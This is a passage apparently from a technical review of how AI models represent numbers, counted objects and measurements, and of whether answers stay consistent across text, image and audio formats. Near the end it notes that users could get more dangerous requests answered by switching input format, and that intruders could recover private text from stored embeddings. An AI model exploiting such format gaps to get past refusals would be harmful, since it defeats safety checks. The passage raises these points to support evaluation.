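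The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that capable models tend to agree on broad relations, such as which kinds of things belong together. This agreement remains after correcting for model size and is clearer when captions are informative. In models trained to produce words or sort images into named categories, the agreement is also strong enough for a rotation to carry part of a concept's effect from one model to another. Calling the agreement "local" is misleading, because the experiments behind that label mostly used the nearest 1% of items in a small collection.

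Broad agreement between two models is weak evidence that they represent finer details alike. For example, a vision model and a language model could both place three dogs near four dogs and far from a car without encoding the difference between three and four in the same way.

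## Numerals, counted objects and numerical data

The word "number" covers three kinds of input. A numeral is a written symbol or word, such as 27, "twenty-seven" or 2.7 × 10¹. A quantity is how many things a picture shows, such as 27 stones on a board. A measurement is a value in a table or a series, such as 27 degrees at noon, and its meaning often depends on the values around it. A model could represent all three well without connecting them.

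### Circles for numerals

Language models' vectors for numerals contain patterns that repeat at regular intervals. One can picture them as a set of circles, each with its own period. On the circle of period $T$, the number $n$ has the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

which comes round again every $T$ numbers. The circle of period 10 is like a clock face with ten hours. It gives a number's last digit and nothing else.

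| Period | Position of 27 | Position of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.68, 0.73) |

The first three circles can't separate 27 from 37, because the numbers differ by 10, which is a multiple of all three periods. A circle of period 100 separates them, but it puts 27 in the same place as 127. With enough circles, every number in a given range has its own combination of positions.

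Circles also suit addition, because adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of the sum, 32.

*Convergent Evolution* took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in order and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. Every pretrained model tested had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and included several that aren't transformers, as well as GloVe word vectors. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

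In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared number embeddings across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The similarities among number embeddings were more consistent across models than those among 1,000 other tokens, though some Phi models fitted less well. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were also the same in all eight models. The exact figure means little, because the researchers chose the largest count that gave perfect agreement, but the other tokens showed no such agreement.

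Their probe for reading a number from an activation $x$ has the circles built in. It gives each candidate value $r$ from 0 to 999 the score

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_j (Wx)_j\,a_j\sin(f_j r+\phi_j),$$

where $W$ and the size $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and shift $\phi_j$ of each wave come from training. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. On ordinary text about subjects such as cooking and medicine, this probe and an earlier one of the same type identified most numbers correctly in nearly every layer, including numbers left out of the training. A probe fitted to one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most others, except the first and last. Probes fitted to artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while those fitted to ordinary text worked on both.

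Long numbers take up several tokens, which the model has to combine. At the last token of a long number, the probe could recover the previous token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for earlier tokens and was near zero for the fifth token before the last.

The code also affects the models' answers. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that a model had got wrong and moved its activations toward a pattern that the probe decodes as the right answer. Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. This is evidence that the code helps cause the answers, but the method can't yet be used to repair arithmetic, because the researchers had to supply the right answer and choose the best strength of the change for each layer.

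### Periodic patterns without readable remainders

*Convergent Evolution* found that a probe often can't read a number's last digit from its embedding, even when the embeddings have a peak at period 10. The study compared several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's probe scored 85, which means it got about 87% of numbers right. The probe for an LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, scored at chance, even though the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10.

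A simplified version of an example from the paper's proof explains how this can happen. Suppose each number's embedding is a single value,

$$e(n)=r+Bm,$$

where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number without its last digit. If $B$ is 0.01, then 27 has the value 7.02, 37 has 7.03 and 34 has 4.03. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 8, and a probe can read the last digit easily. If $B$ is 3, then 27 has the value 7 + 6 = 13, but so does 34, with 4 + 9. The average for numbers ending in 7 is still 3 higher than the average for those ending in 4, whatever $B$ is, and the Fourier peak depends only on such averages. The peak therefore stays the same while the individual numbers become impossible to sort.

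Whether the digits are readable depends on what the model can learn from the surrounding text. Moving number sequences into unrelated passages lowered the transformer's score for the last digit from 85 to 29. Replacing every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency lowered the score to chance. The peaks remained after both changes. The optimiser and the architecture also mattered, and adding connections that let information skip layers made the digits readable in the LSTM.

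Models can also learn the code from arithmetic. Llama 3's tokenizer splits a nine-digit number into three groups of three digits. To add two such numbers, the model has to work out each group's sum modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits and carrying the rest. Models trained on this task scored nearly perfectly on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Models trained only on sums below 1,000, where every number is one token, stayed near chance.

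The periodic code a model uses for numbers depends on the number system in its training data. After training on addition in base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 could be read from the model's internal representations. The periods therefore reflect how people write numbers, and two models with the same periodic code may share only the decimal system. There is little reason to expect an image encoder to develop a circular representation with period 10, because a pile of 27 stones has no last digit until someone writes down the total.

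### Size across notations

Size is a better candidate for a property that numerals and pictures could share, and it doesn't depend on notation, since 570 and 5.7 × 10² are equally large. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict a number's base-2 logarithm from a model's activation at the end of the numeral. On this scale, 100 is as far from 200 as 1,000 is from 2,000.

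A single probe read numbers in both decimal and scientific notation from Mistral-7B with a median error of 2.3% on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". On text from scientific papers, the median error rose to 19%, and the probe accounted for only about half of the variation. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent in different directions.

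Even the good result depends on training the probe on both notations. A probe trained on only one notation explained 34% or 56% of the variation in the other, depending on which notation it was trained on. Some direction therefore encodes a number's size in both notations, but the direction that best fits one notation generally isn't the one that fits the other.

In the same study, seven small open models had to pick the larger of two numbers written in different notations. They were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear classifier trained on their activations was right 93% to 99% of the time. All the models compared two numerals in the same notation perfectly. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% on mixed notations.

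The classifier may have computed part of the comparison itself. If an activation contains the logarithms of both numbers, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other, so the classifier can make a comparison that the model never made. Yuchi and colleagues partly address this by showing that, in four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on close pairs than a comparison of the two sizes read by their other probe. Training also gives some evidence that the representation matters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding a reward for activations from which a classifier could read the comparison raised it to 95%, although one model got slightly worse.

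In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) studied how Llama 3 and Mistral represent 26 values from 1 to 1,000. The distances between the representations followed the difference in logarithms far better than the plain difference, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. This is compatible with the periodic code, since one vector can contain both. The test could hardly have detected the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, because all its values above 15 are multiples of ten, which each of those circles puts at the same point.

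Cacioli also pushed activations along the direction for size and measured how the models' answers to comparison questions changed. In an early layer of Llama 3, this shifted the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In the late layer where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had barely more effect than a random one. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's preprint and covers one direction per layer, but it suggests that the layer with the clearest representation may not be the one the model uses.

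### Counting objects in pictures

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that can count in text can use that skill on pictures. They built a small vision-language model with a two-layer image encoder and a two-layer language part. It learned to count up to 99 marked characters in text, but its training pictures showed at most 49 black stones on a Go board. Each board also had white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the model couldn't rely on the total area covered by stones.

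In text, the model was right every time up to 99 and failed above that. In pictures, it was right every time up to 49 and never from 50 on, even though it could already write the numerals from 50 to 99.

To find where the process breaks down, the researchers used a probe on the image encoder to decide whether each of the board's 361 positions held a black stone, then added up its decisions. The total matched the true number even for boards with 120 stones, so the encoder still contained the information about the stones. The researchers also hid individual stones from the model on boards it could count. Hiding up to three lowered its answer by exactly that number almost every time, but hiding five did so in only about three-quarters of cases. The model therefore does count from the stones the probe finds.

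But the probe only identifies the stones, which the researchers then count. Just as a list of 75 names doesn't contain the number 75, a model could mark 75 positions correctly without representing the total.

The comparison task is better evidence that the model represents the total in some form. The model received a picture and a sequence of characters and had to classify whether they contained the same number of items. It had again trained only on pictures with up to 49 stones. For pictures with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy began to fall partway through this range, and above 99 stones it was no better than guessing. The model could thus relate quantities in pictures to quantities in text even when it couldn't name those quantities.

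This ability is far from exact, though. A model that reliably answered 40% of cases correctly and chose at random in the rest would also score 70%. Difficulty depends on the pairs, since a rough impression is enough to tell 75 stones from 30 characters, but telling 75 from 74 requires counting.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails when converting a quantity into a numeral. They propose that it has separate number representations for pictures and text, with no general way to convert one to the other, and call this the fractured magnitude hypothesis. Their comparison result is in tension with the strong form of this hypothesis, because matching 75 stones to 75 characters requires at least a rough common measure.

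The evidence from attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, is also weaker than it looks. In about 74% of cases, the heads that were essential for counting in pictures didn't overlap with those essential for counting in text. But the model's language part has only four heads, so if each task depended on one head picked at random, there would be no overlap in 75% of cases.

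The wrong answers suggest a simpler explanation for part of the failure. They clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, or were blank. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on pictures, every answer that began with 5 or 6 was a single digit. When shown 57 stones, it might therefore write 5 and stop. The researchers didn't test this, but it would make a model fail to name quantities even if it had a common representation of them.

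They also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, on small boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy dropped above five stones and was close to guessing above eight, but it counted characters in text much better. As before, adding up a probe's decisions gave almost exactly the right total, which supports the claim that the image encoder isn't the main problem. Qwen3-VL has surely seen pictures of ten or fifteen things in training, so this doesn't test counting beyond the training range. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison task with this model.

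### Controlled images

It is hard to tell why a model miscounts objects in real photographs, because more objects usually also cover more area and stand closer together. For *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 images of apples, butterflies and human figures in which they varied such properties separately. Each image contains one of twelve quantities between 1 and 100, and some images show the objects as plain silhouettes or dots.

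Of the seven models tested, four got 71% to 84% of the images right, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest. The other three, including CLIP, got 16% to 27%. Accuracy varied much more between models than between types of image.

Qwen3-VL scored far higher here than on the Go boards, but here the models had the help of a list of the twelve possible answers. The larger answers were far apart (29, 46, 74 and 100), so a model that mistook 74 apples for about 70 could still choose correctly. Even with this help, the four stronger models' accuracy fell from 95% for one to four objects to 52% for more than 20, and above 50 objects they tended to guess too low.

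In one control, the researchers kept the total area of the objects constant so that models couldn't use it to estimate the number of objects. But this meant making each object smaller as the number rose, so a model could use the size of a single object instead. The weaker models did improve by 12 percentage points on these images.

Fu and colleagues also trained probes on each model's layers, using pictures of coloured dots. The probes could read the number of dots early in the image encoders of both strong and weak models. In the last layers of the language part, the number remained readable in the strong models but faded quickly in the weak ones. This agrees with Pang and colleagues about where the problem arises, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't intervene on the models.

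As on the Go board, some of the counting may come from the method, because the probes used the average of all patch vectors. If one component is 1 for a patch with a dot and 0 for an empty patch, its average over 256 patches is the number of dots divided by 256. The encoder's separate summary vector avoids this problem. It contained little information about number in the early layers, but the amount gradually rose to match that in the patches, so by the end the encoder itself had gathered some information about the quantity into one vector.

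The researchers also checked how the language parts of these models arrange written numbers, using the sentence "The number is n" for every number from 1 to 100. In the stronger models, the numbers were almost in order along the main direction of variation, with logarithmic spacing. The order was less regular in the weaker models. This could mean that a good representation of written numbers helps a model name the number of objects it sees, but newer and larger models may simply be better at both. InternVL3-1B also doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the lowest counting score even though its numbers were fairly orderly.

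### Measurements in series and tables

A series of measurements has no single number that can be matched with a caption. If a sensor records 12.1, 12.4, 12.9 and 13.6, a person might describe the readings as "a steady rise", which also fits many other series. A line plot of the readings keeps nearly all the information.

Yashwante and Yu (2026), in *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, compared encoders for time series, images and text, using series with matching plots and captions. When the encoders had been trained independently, their vectors for the same item were nearly at right angles. This doesn't count against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because such encoders use different coordinates.

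The researchers then left the encoders unchanged and trained small networks on top of them to map all three formats into one space. The training used a contrastive loss like CLIP's for each pair of formats. They did this with 34 combinations of encoders, and the table gives averages over a representative selection. The cosine margin is the average cosine for matching items minus the average for mismatched ones. The Procrustes disparity measures how much the two sets of vectors still differ after the best rotation, so lower is better.

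| Pair | Cosine margin | Procrustes disparity | Mutual nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series and plot | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Plot and caption | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Series and caption | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

Training brought matching items much closer together, but only about a tenth of an item's nearest neighbours in one format were also its nearest neighbours in another. Series matched their plots best and their captions worst. Larger encoders improved the match between series and captions the most, but it remained the weakest at every size.

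Cutting the captions down to a few phrases made the match worse, but training with captions that contained more than twice as much information as the originals changed no score by more than 0.01.

An encoder trained contrastively may not represent an exact value in a report, just as it may not represent the number in "three dogs". If one report in a batch says that a company's sales rose by 2% and the other texts are about football and weather, the encoder can match the report correctly without distinguishing 2% from 20%. Tables could provide harder examples, because two rows can be identical except for one value. To match each row with its description, an encoder would have to represent that value.

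### Sharing in each of the four senses

Even within text, two expressions for the same quantity often don't have similar vectors. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four language models sentences containing the numbers from 1 to 9 and found that digits and number words formed separate groups. In Cacioli's tests, two different durations in the same unit were represented more similarly than equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. A model that doesn't place these two phrases close together is unlikely to place a picture of a clock close to either.

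Relations between quantities are much more consistent across formats. In Hu and colleagues' maps, digits and number words were in different places but seemed to follow the same order. They also compared how numbers were represented across tasks, such as giving a quantity or naming the next number. After they rotated the representations to match as closely as possible, the remaining difference between tasks averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. However, nine numbers in a row are an easy pattern to match. The comparison task shows that a model can roughly relate quantities in pictures to text. After training, series of measurements share broad structure with their plots but few close neighbours.

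There is some evidence that models use common features for different written forms of numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found that a single direction separated odd numbers from even ones for both digits and words, and that it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for size. The probe that reads size in two notations is similar evidence. Neither counting study identified a feature that is active both for three objects in a picture and for the numeral 3.

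Interventions have also connected number words to digits but not to counted objects. Wu and colleagues, in their work on the Semantic Hub Hypothesis, used vectors from English number words to change how language models completed sums written in digits. Hiding stones in a picture changes the count a model gives, but this removes part of the picture and doesn't involve a representation from text. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would add the difference between a model's vectors for "four" and "three" to its activations for a photograph of three dogs, and then ask how many dogs there are.

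## Whether models give the same answer when the format changes

To test whether format changes a model's answers, researchers can give it the same question as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as a mixture of the two, and compare the answers. This is more direct than comparing how well a model counts typed characters with how well it counts stones on a board, because those two tasks differ in more than format.

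### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Consistency is the share on which it gives the same answer in every format. In this made-up example, a model answers ten multiple-choice questions in three formats.

| Question | Correct | Text | Image | Mixed | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | B | C | no |
| 2 | D | A | D | D | no |
| 3 | A | A | C | B | no |
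| 4 | C | C | D | C | no |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | yes |
| 6 | A | A | A | A | yes |
| 7 | D | D | D | D | yes |
| 8 | C | C | C | C | yes |
| 9 | A | A | A | A | yes |
| 10 | B | B | B | B | yes |

The model scores 80% in each of three formats but gives the same answer in all three on only six questions. With these scores, agreement could range from 40%, if every mistake fell on a different question, to 100%, if the model made the same mistakes each time.

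van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, introduced a benchmark called REST with three measures of this kind. The render-equivalence rate is the share of questions with the same answer in all formats, here 60%. Max modal coverage is the share the model gets right in at least one format, here 100%. The cross-modality failure rate is the share of those solvable questions that the model gets wrong in some other format, here 40%.

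Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same on the general-knowledge test MMLU whether the questions were given as text (72.6%), images (72.9%) or a mixture of the two (71.8%). But it failed in at least one format on a quarter of the questions it could solve.

Consistency isn't enough by itself, since a model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent. For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that both interpret and generate images, separates agreement from factual accuracy and warns of "coherent hallucination".

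### REST and REST+

REST takes questions from MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (maths word problems). It adds 150 new puzzles with equations such as 2A + B = 15. No model could have seen these puzzles in training. In the mixed format, part of the question is an image and the rest is text. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format, but they turned off or minimised the built-in reasoning modes of GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so the scores may understate what those models can do.

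To rule out misread text, the researchers left out questions that were long or contained mathematical typesetting, and asked each model to transcribe every image. The main scores count only questions where the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. Excluding the other questions made little difference, raising GPT-5-mini's consistency by less than 0.1 points and Gemma 3 4B's from 52.3% to 53.9%.

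REST+ varies the appearance of the images. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten images. Nine of the images cover every combination of three fonts and three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured type. The table gives the scores published in December 2025 for all 15 models on correctly transcribed questions.

| Model | REST consistency (%) | REST failure rate (%) | REST+ consistency (%) |
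|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Small | 73.6 | 23.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
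| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 24.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 14.1 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 5.8 |

The two consistency columns aren't directly comparable. REST averages four sets of questions and compares three answers, while REST+ uses only MMLU and compares up to eleven, which gives a model more chances to give inconsistent answers.

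Most models did best with typed text, but not all. InternVL3-14B did slightly better with images on all three established tests.

Some of the inconsistency may come from general unreliability. On the equation puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 42.7% with text, 34.7% with the mixture and 49.3% with images. It got all three right 13.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 7% expected if success in one format were unrelated to success in another. A model that often makes algebra mistakes would produce a similar result if it received the same typed puzzle three times with small changes in wording. General unreliability can have less effect on models with consistency in the 90s, such as GPT-5-mini.

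### Resolution, colour and image tokens

Lower resolution reduced consistency in several models, though sometimes only because they misread the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the images perfectly at 200 dots per inch, but 57.4% at 50. Its consistency over all questions fell from 76.3% to 53.6%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only correctly read images. GPT-5-mini's consistency still fell from 84.0% to 75.1% on correctly read images, so misreading doesn't fully explain its drop.

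Every model answered more accurately with at least one text colour than with black at the same resolution, and red and yellow often did best. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the best of six scores will usually beat a single score, even if colour has no effect. Each of the six colours also appeared on only about 180 questions, so chance can easily move a score by three points.

Font made little difference in REST+, where most models' accuracy varied by no more than two points. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy varied by up to 47 points. A likely reason for the difference is that they included a handwriting font, which caused the largest drops. They suggest instead that the results differ because they measured accuracy while REST measures consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues also reported accuracy for each font.

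The number of image tokens doesn't predict consistency well. InternVL3-14B, the most consistent model on REST+, and InternVL3-2B, which was much less consistent, both used about 1,600 tokens for an image whose text took 168. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the only model to do better with images than with text while using fewer tokens. At the lowest resolution, it used 106 tokens per image, compared with 142 for the text, and scored 1.8 points higher with images.

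### Newer models and shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, in March 2026. They compared typed text with images of the same questions. They also used images of real documents, with pages of scientific papers for QASPER and screenshots of Wikipedia for SQuAD.

| Model | Test | Text (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | 95.8 | 96.5 |
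| GPT-5.2 | QASPER | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | SQuAD | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 30.7 |

These accuracies show that text isn't always the better format, but they don't measure how often the answers matched across formats. The QASPER images contained only the relevant pages of each paper, so part of that gain may come from having less to search.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to reasoning. When the question came as an image, the models skipped steps and wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter than when it was typed. They could often read the image well enough to solve the problem. InternVL3-8B solved 42.5% of the GSM8K problems from images, but 87.9% when it first transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a new typed question.

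The researchers then trained two open models to respond to images with their own text-based reasoning. This raised the models' accuracy on images to at least the level of their accuracy on text. The result is good evidence that the models could already solve the problems, although the training also gave them practice with image questions. Short reasoning can't explain all the inconsistency, because REST asked models for step-by-step reasoning in every format and still found inconsistent answers.

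*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" in MMLU questions with pictures of the things themselves, a broader test of images than pictures of written words. In results published in July 2026, all 42 models, including Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 from that year, did worse on the picture versions, by 19.6 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest drop, 4.2 points, and the Claude models averaged 8.3. Models trained to reason dropped by 10.1 points on average and the others by 25.5. Prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help.

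Adding blank images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra length didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Pictures of the written word caused a much smaller drop than pictures of the thing it names, which suggests that much of the drop comes from failing to recognise what a picture stands for.

Some pictures were probably ambiguous. When two people tried to pick the intended concept from four options, they were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. At an error rate of 10% per picture, a question with 4.6 pictures, the average number, would have at least one misidentified picture about 38% of the time. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that another model could still answer from captions of the pictures, but a caption can identify a concept that is unclear from the picture alone.

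### Adding sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to audio. Each of its 10,220 questions has a context, such as a recording of a barking dog, and four possible answers. The context can be text, an image or video, or audio, and the answers are in one of the other two formats. This gives six versions of each question, or 61,320 in all. In the October 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of any model, 70.6%, compared with 91.5% for people.

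| Context | Answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Text | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| Text | Vision | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| Audio | Text | 71.0 | 92.4 |
| Text | Audio | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision | Audio | 60.8 | 86.4 |
| Audio | Vision | 58.9 | 91.5 |

Wang and colleagues compare two formats by holding the third fixed. Replacing text with audio lowers Gemini's score from 88.6% to 60.8% when the answers change format, and from 79.8% to 58.9% when the context does. They add the two drops to get a disparity of −49, so the average drop is about 24 points. By the same calculation, the average drop is about 16 points when audio replaces vision and about 8 when vision replaces text.

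Swapping the formats of the question and the answer choices also changes scores. Gemini scored 8.8 points higher when choosing a text for a picture than when choosing a picture for a text, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored almost 17 points higher. The second task requires looking at four pictures instead of one, which may make it harder regardless of how well a model connects the formats. People also scored 3.8 points lower on it.

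XModBench measures consistency by how much a model's accuracy varies across the six versions of the questions. PandaGPT has the lowest standard deviation of the models tested, at 0.5 points, but its average accuracy of 24.7% is about what guessing among four answers would give. Showing whether a model gives the same answer in each format requires comparing its answers question by question, as REST does.

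### Similar vectors and consistent answers

van Sprang and colleagues suggest that inconsistency arises when text and image vectors lie in different regions. They took 1,000 items from ImageNet and gave open models each item as a photograph, as a picture of its written label and as typed text. They averaged the activations over each input's tokens, then counted how often an image's most similar text by cosine was its own label, keeping the best score from any layer. Models with higher scores tended to be more consistent on REST.

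The score doesn't directly measure whether the vectors lie in different regions. As in Chameleon, images can be more similar to their own text than to other texts and still be far from all of them. The correlation is also based on at most eleven models of very different ability. REST scores rose with scores on MMMU, a general test of understanding images and text, so better models may do better on both measures. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether making the vectors more similar improves consistency.

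Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked inside three models that process text, images and audio. They used XModBench questions with the context as either audio or an image, and took the activation $h$ at the position where the model chooses A, B, C or D. A probe trained to predict the chosen letter uses three directions in the activation space, which they call the Answer Subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, the rest of the activation is

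$$r=(I-QQ^\top)h.$$

A second probe used the two values of $r$, one from audio and one from the image, to predict whether the model's two answers would differ. It was right about 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of probe scored 50% to 65% when given only the Answer Subspace. Cho and Park conclude that the information that predicts disagreement lies mostly outside the Answer Subspace.

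That conclusion applies only to what a linear probe can detect. Suppose there are two possible answers, coded 1 and −1. The model's answers in the two formats match for the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates matches from mismatches, but their product does. The Answer Subspace gives each answer with at least 93% accuracy, so comparing the two answers reveals nearly every disagreement.

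The interventions are stronger evidence of what affects the answers. Cho and Park pushed activations toward a different letter within the Answer Subspace, which changed 83% to 100% of the answers at the largest strength. A push of the same strength along the two main directions that predict disagreement changed at most 5%. However, they measured strength relative to the normal variation in each subspace, so the pushes differed in absolute size. In one test of Qwen2.5-Omni, where the absolute sizes can be matched approximately, the gap was much smaller, with pushes along the answer directions changing 9% of the answers and pushes along the disagreement directions changing 1.5%.

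They then took questions on which the model gave the same answer for audio and images. Pushing the activation for only one format made the answers differ in 77% to 100% of cases, while pushing the activations for both made them differ in 5% to 25%.

This shows that separating the answer representations can cause disagreement, but not why they separate in ordinary use. Any change that alters only one of two matching answers will make them disagree. The largest push was 40 standard deviations, while the two formats were typically only two to three standard deviations apart in natural disagreements. At five standard deviations or less, pushing one format produced no more disagreement than pushing both. When the researchers instead removed the Answer Subspace, at most 9 of 240 answers changed.

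Neither study tests whether bringing text and image vectors closer together would make answers more consistent. The training experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest, but it changed how models reason about images and didn't measure how similar their text and image vectors were.

### Evaluating a model in more than one format

A safety or capability test in text shows how a model handles text, but the result may not hold for other formats. A text-only test can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. InternVL3-2B solved 14.0% of the equation puzzles as text and 33.3% as images, so a text-only test would have underestimated it. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the share of questions it solves in at least one format.

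A model can also pass safety tests at the same rate in two formats while failing on different requests in each. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests as text and 98 of the same 100 as images. A user who can choose the format can get two requests answered if the model answers the same two in both formats, but four if it answers a different two in each. Google DeepMind found low violation rates for Gemma 4 with both text and images, which limits how large this problem can be on the requests the company tested, but only results for each request would show whether the model answers the same ones in both formats.

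## Turning shared vectors back into data

A decoder is a network that turns vectors back into text, pictures or other data. If two formats have similar vectors for the same content, a decoder trained on one format can also work on the other. For example, a developer can train a decoder to rebuild captions from their vectors, then give it the vectors of photographs and have it write captions for them, without training it on any photographs.

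Developers decode shared vectors to avoid collecting paired data or to generate more of it. An intruder can use a similar method to recover private text from a database of stored vectors. In both cases, the result depends on what the vector contains and what the decoder learned in training.

### Captioners trained only on text

*Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP* (Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson, 2022) introduced a captioner of this kind, called CapDec.

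1. CLIP's text encoder turns a caption $T$ into an embedding $\psi(T)$. The encoder itself doesn't change during training.
2. The training program adds random noise $n$ to the embedding.
3. A decoder $C$, made of a small connecting network and the language model GPT-2, tries to rebuild the caption. Training minimises $\sum_T \ell\big(C(\psi(T)+n),\,T\big)$, where $\ell$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token.
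4. After training, CLIP's image encoder turns a photograph $I$ into an embedding $\phi(I)$, and the decoder writes the caption $C(\phi(I))$.

Without the noise, the decoder rebuilt captions well but described photographs inaccurately. Nukrai and colleagues suspected that CLIP's modality gap was the cause. A simplified example with three components shows the problem.

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| Caption "a dog on a beach" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
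| Caption "a cat on a sofa" | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Photograph of a dog on a beach | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

The photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog caption and −0.36 with the cat caption, so a search still finds the right caption. But the decoder was trained only on vectors with a third component of 0.6, so its training didn't determine what it should write when that component is −0.6.

Noise makes the decoder less dependent on exact positions, because the decoder has to produce the same caption from many slightly different vectors. Nukrai and colleagues chose the amount of noise by measuring how much the embeddings of five captions for the same photograph differ, using only 15 photographs. The resulting variance was 0.016 per component. For a vector of length 1 with 512 components, the noise has a typical length of about 2.9. In any single direction, however, the typical shift is only about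 0.13, so captions that clearly differ in some direction remain distinguishable.

Two further tests support the researchers' explanation. Noise didn't help the decoder rebuild captions from text embeddings, nor did it help a captioner trained on real image–caption pairs. It helped only when a decoder trained on text embeddings was given image embeddings instead.

### Shifting, projecting and retrieving

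A developer can also shift the image vectors toward the text vectors. In the example, the mean text vector has a third component of 0.6 and the mean image vector has −0.6, so adding 1.2 to the third component of the photograph's vector makes it match its caption's vector exactly. Real gaps between image and text vectors are less regular. When Nukrai and colleagues shifted CLIP's image embeddings by the difference between the means, the captions were better than CapDec's at noise variances below 0.01, but worse overall.

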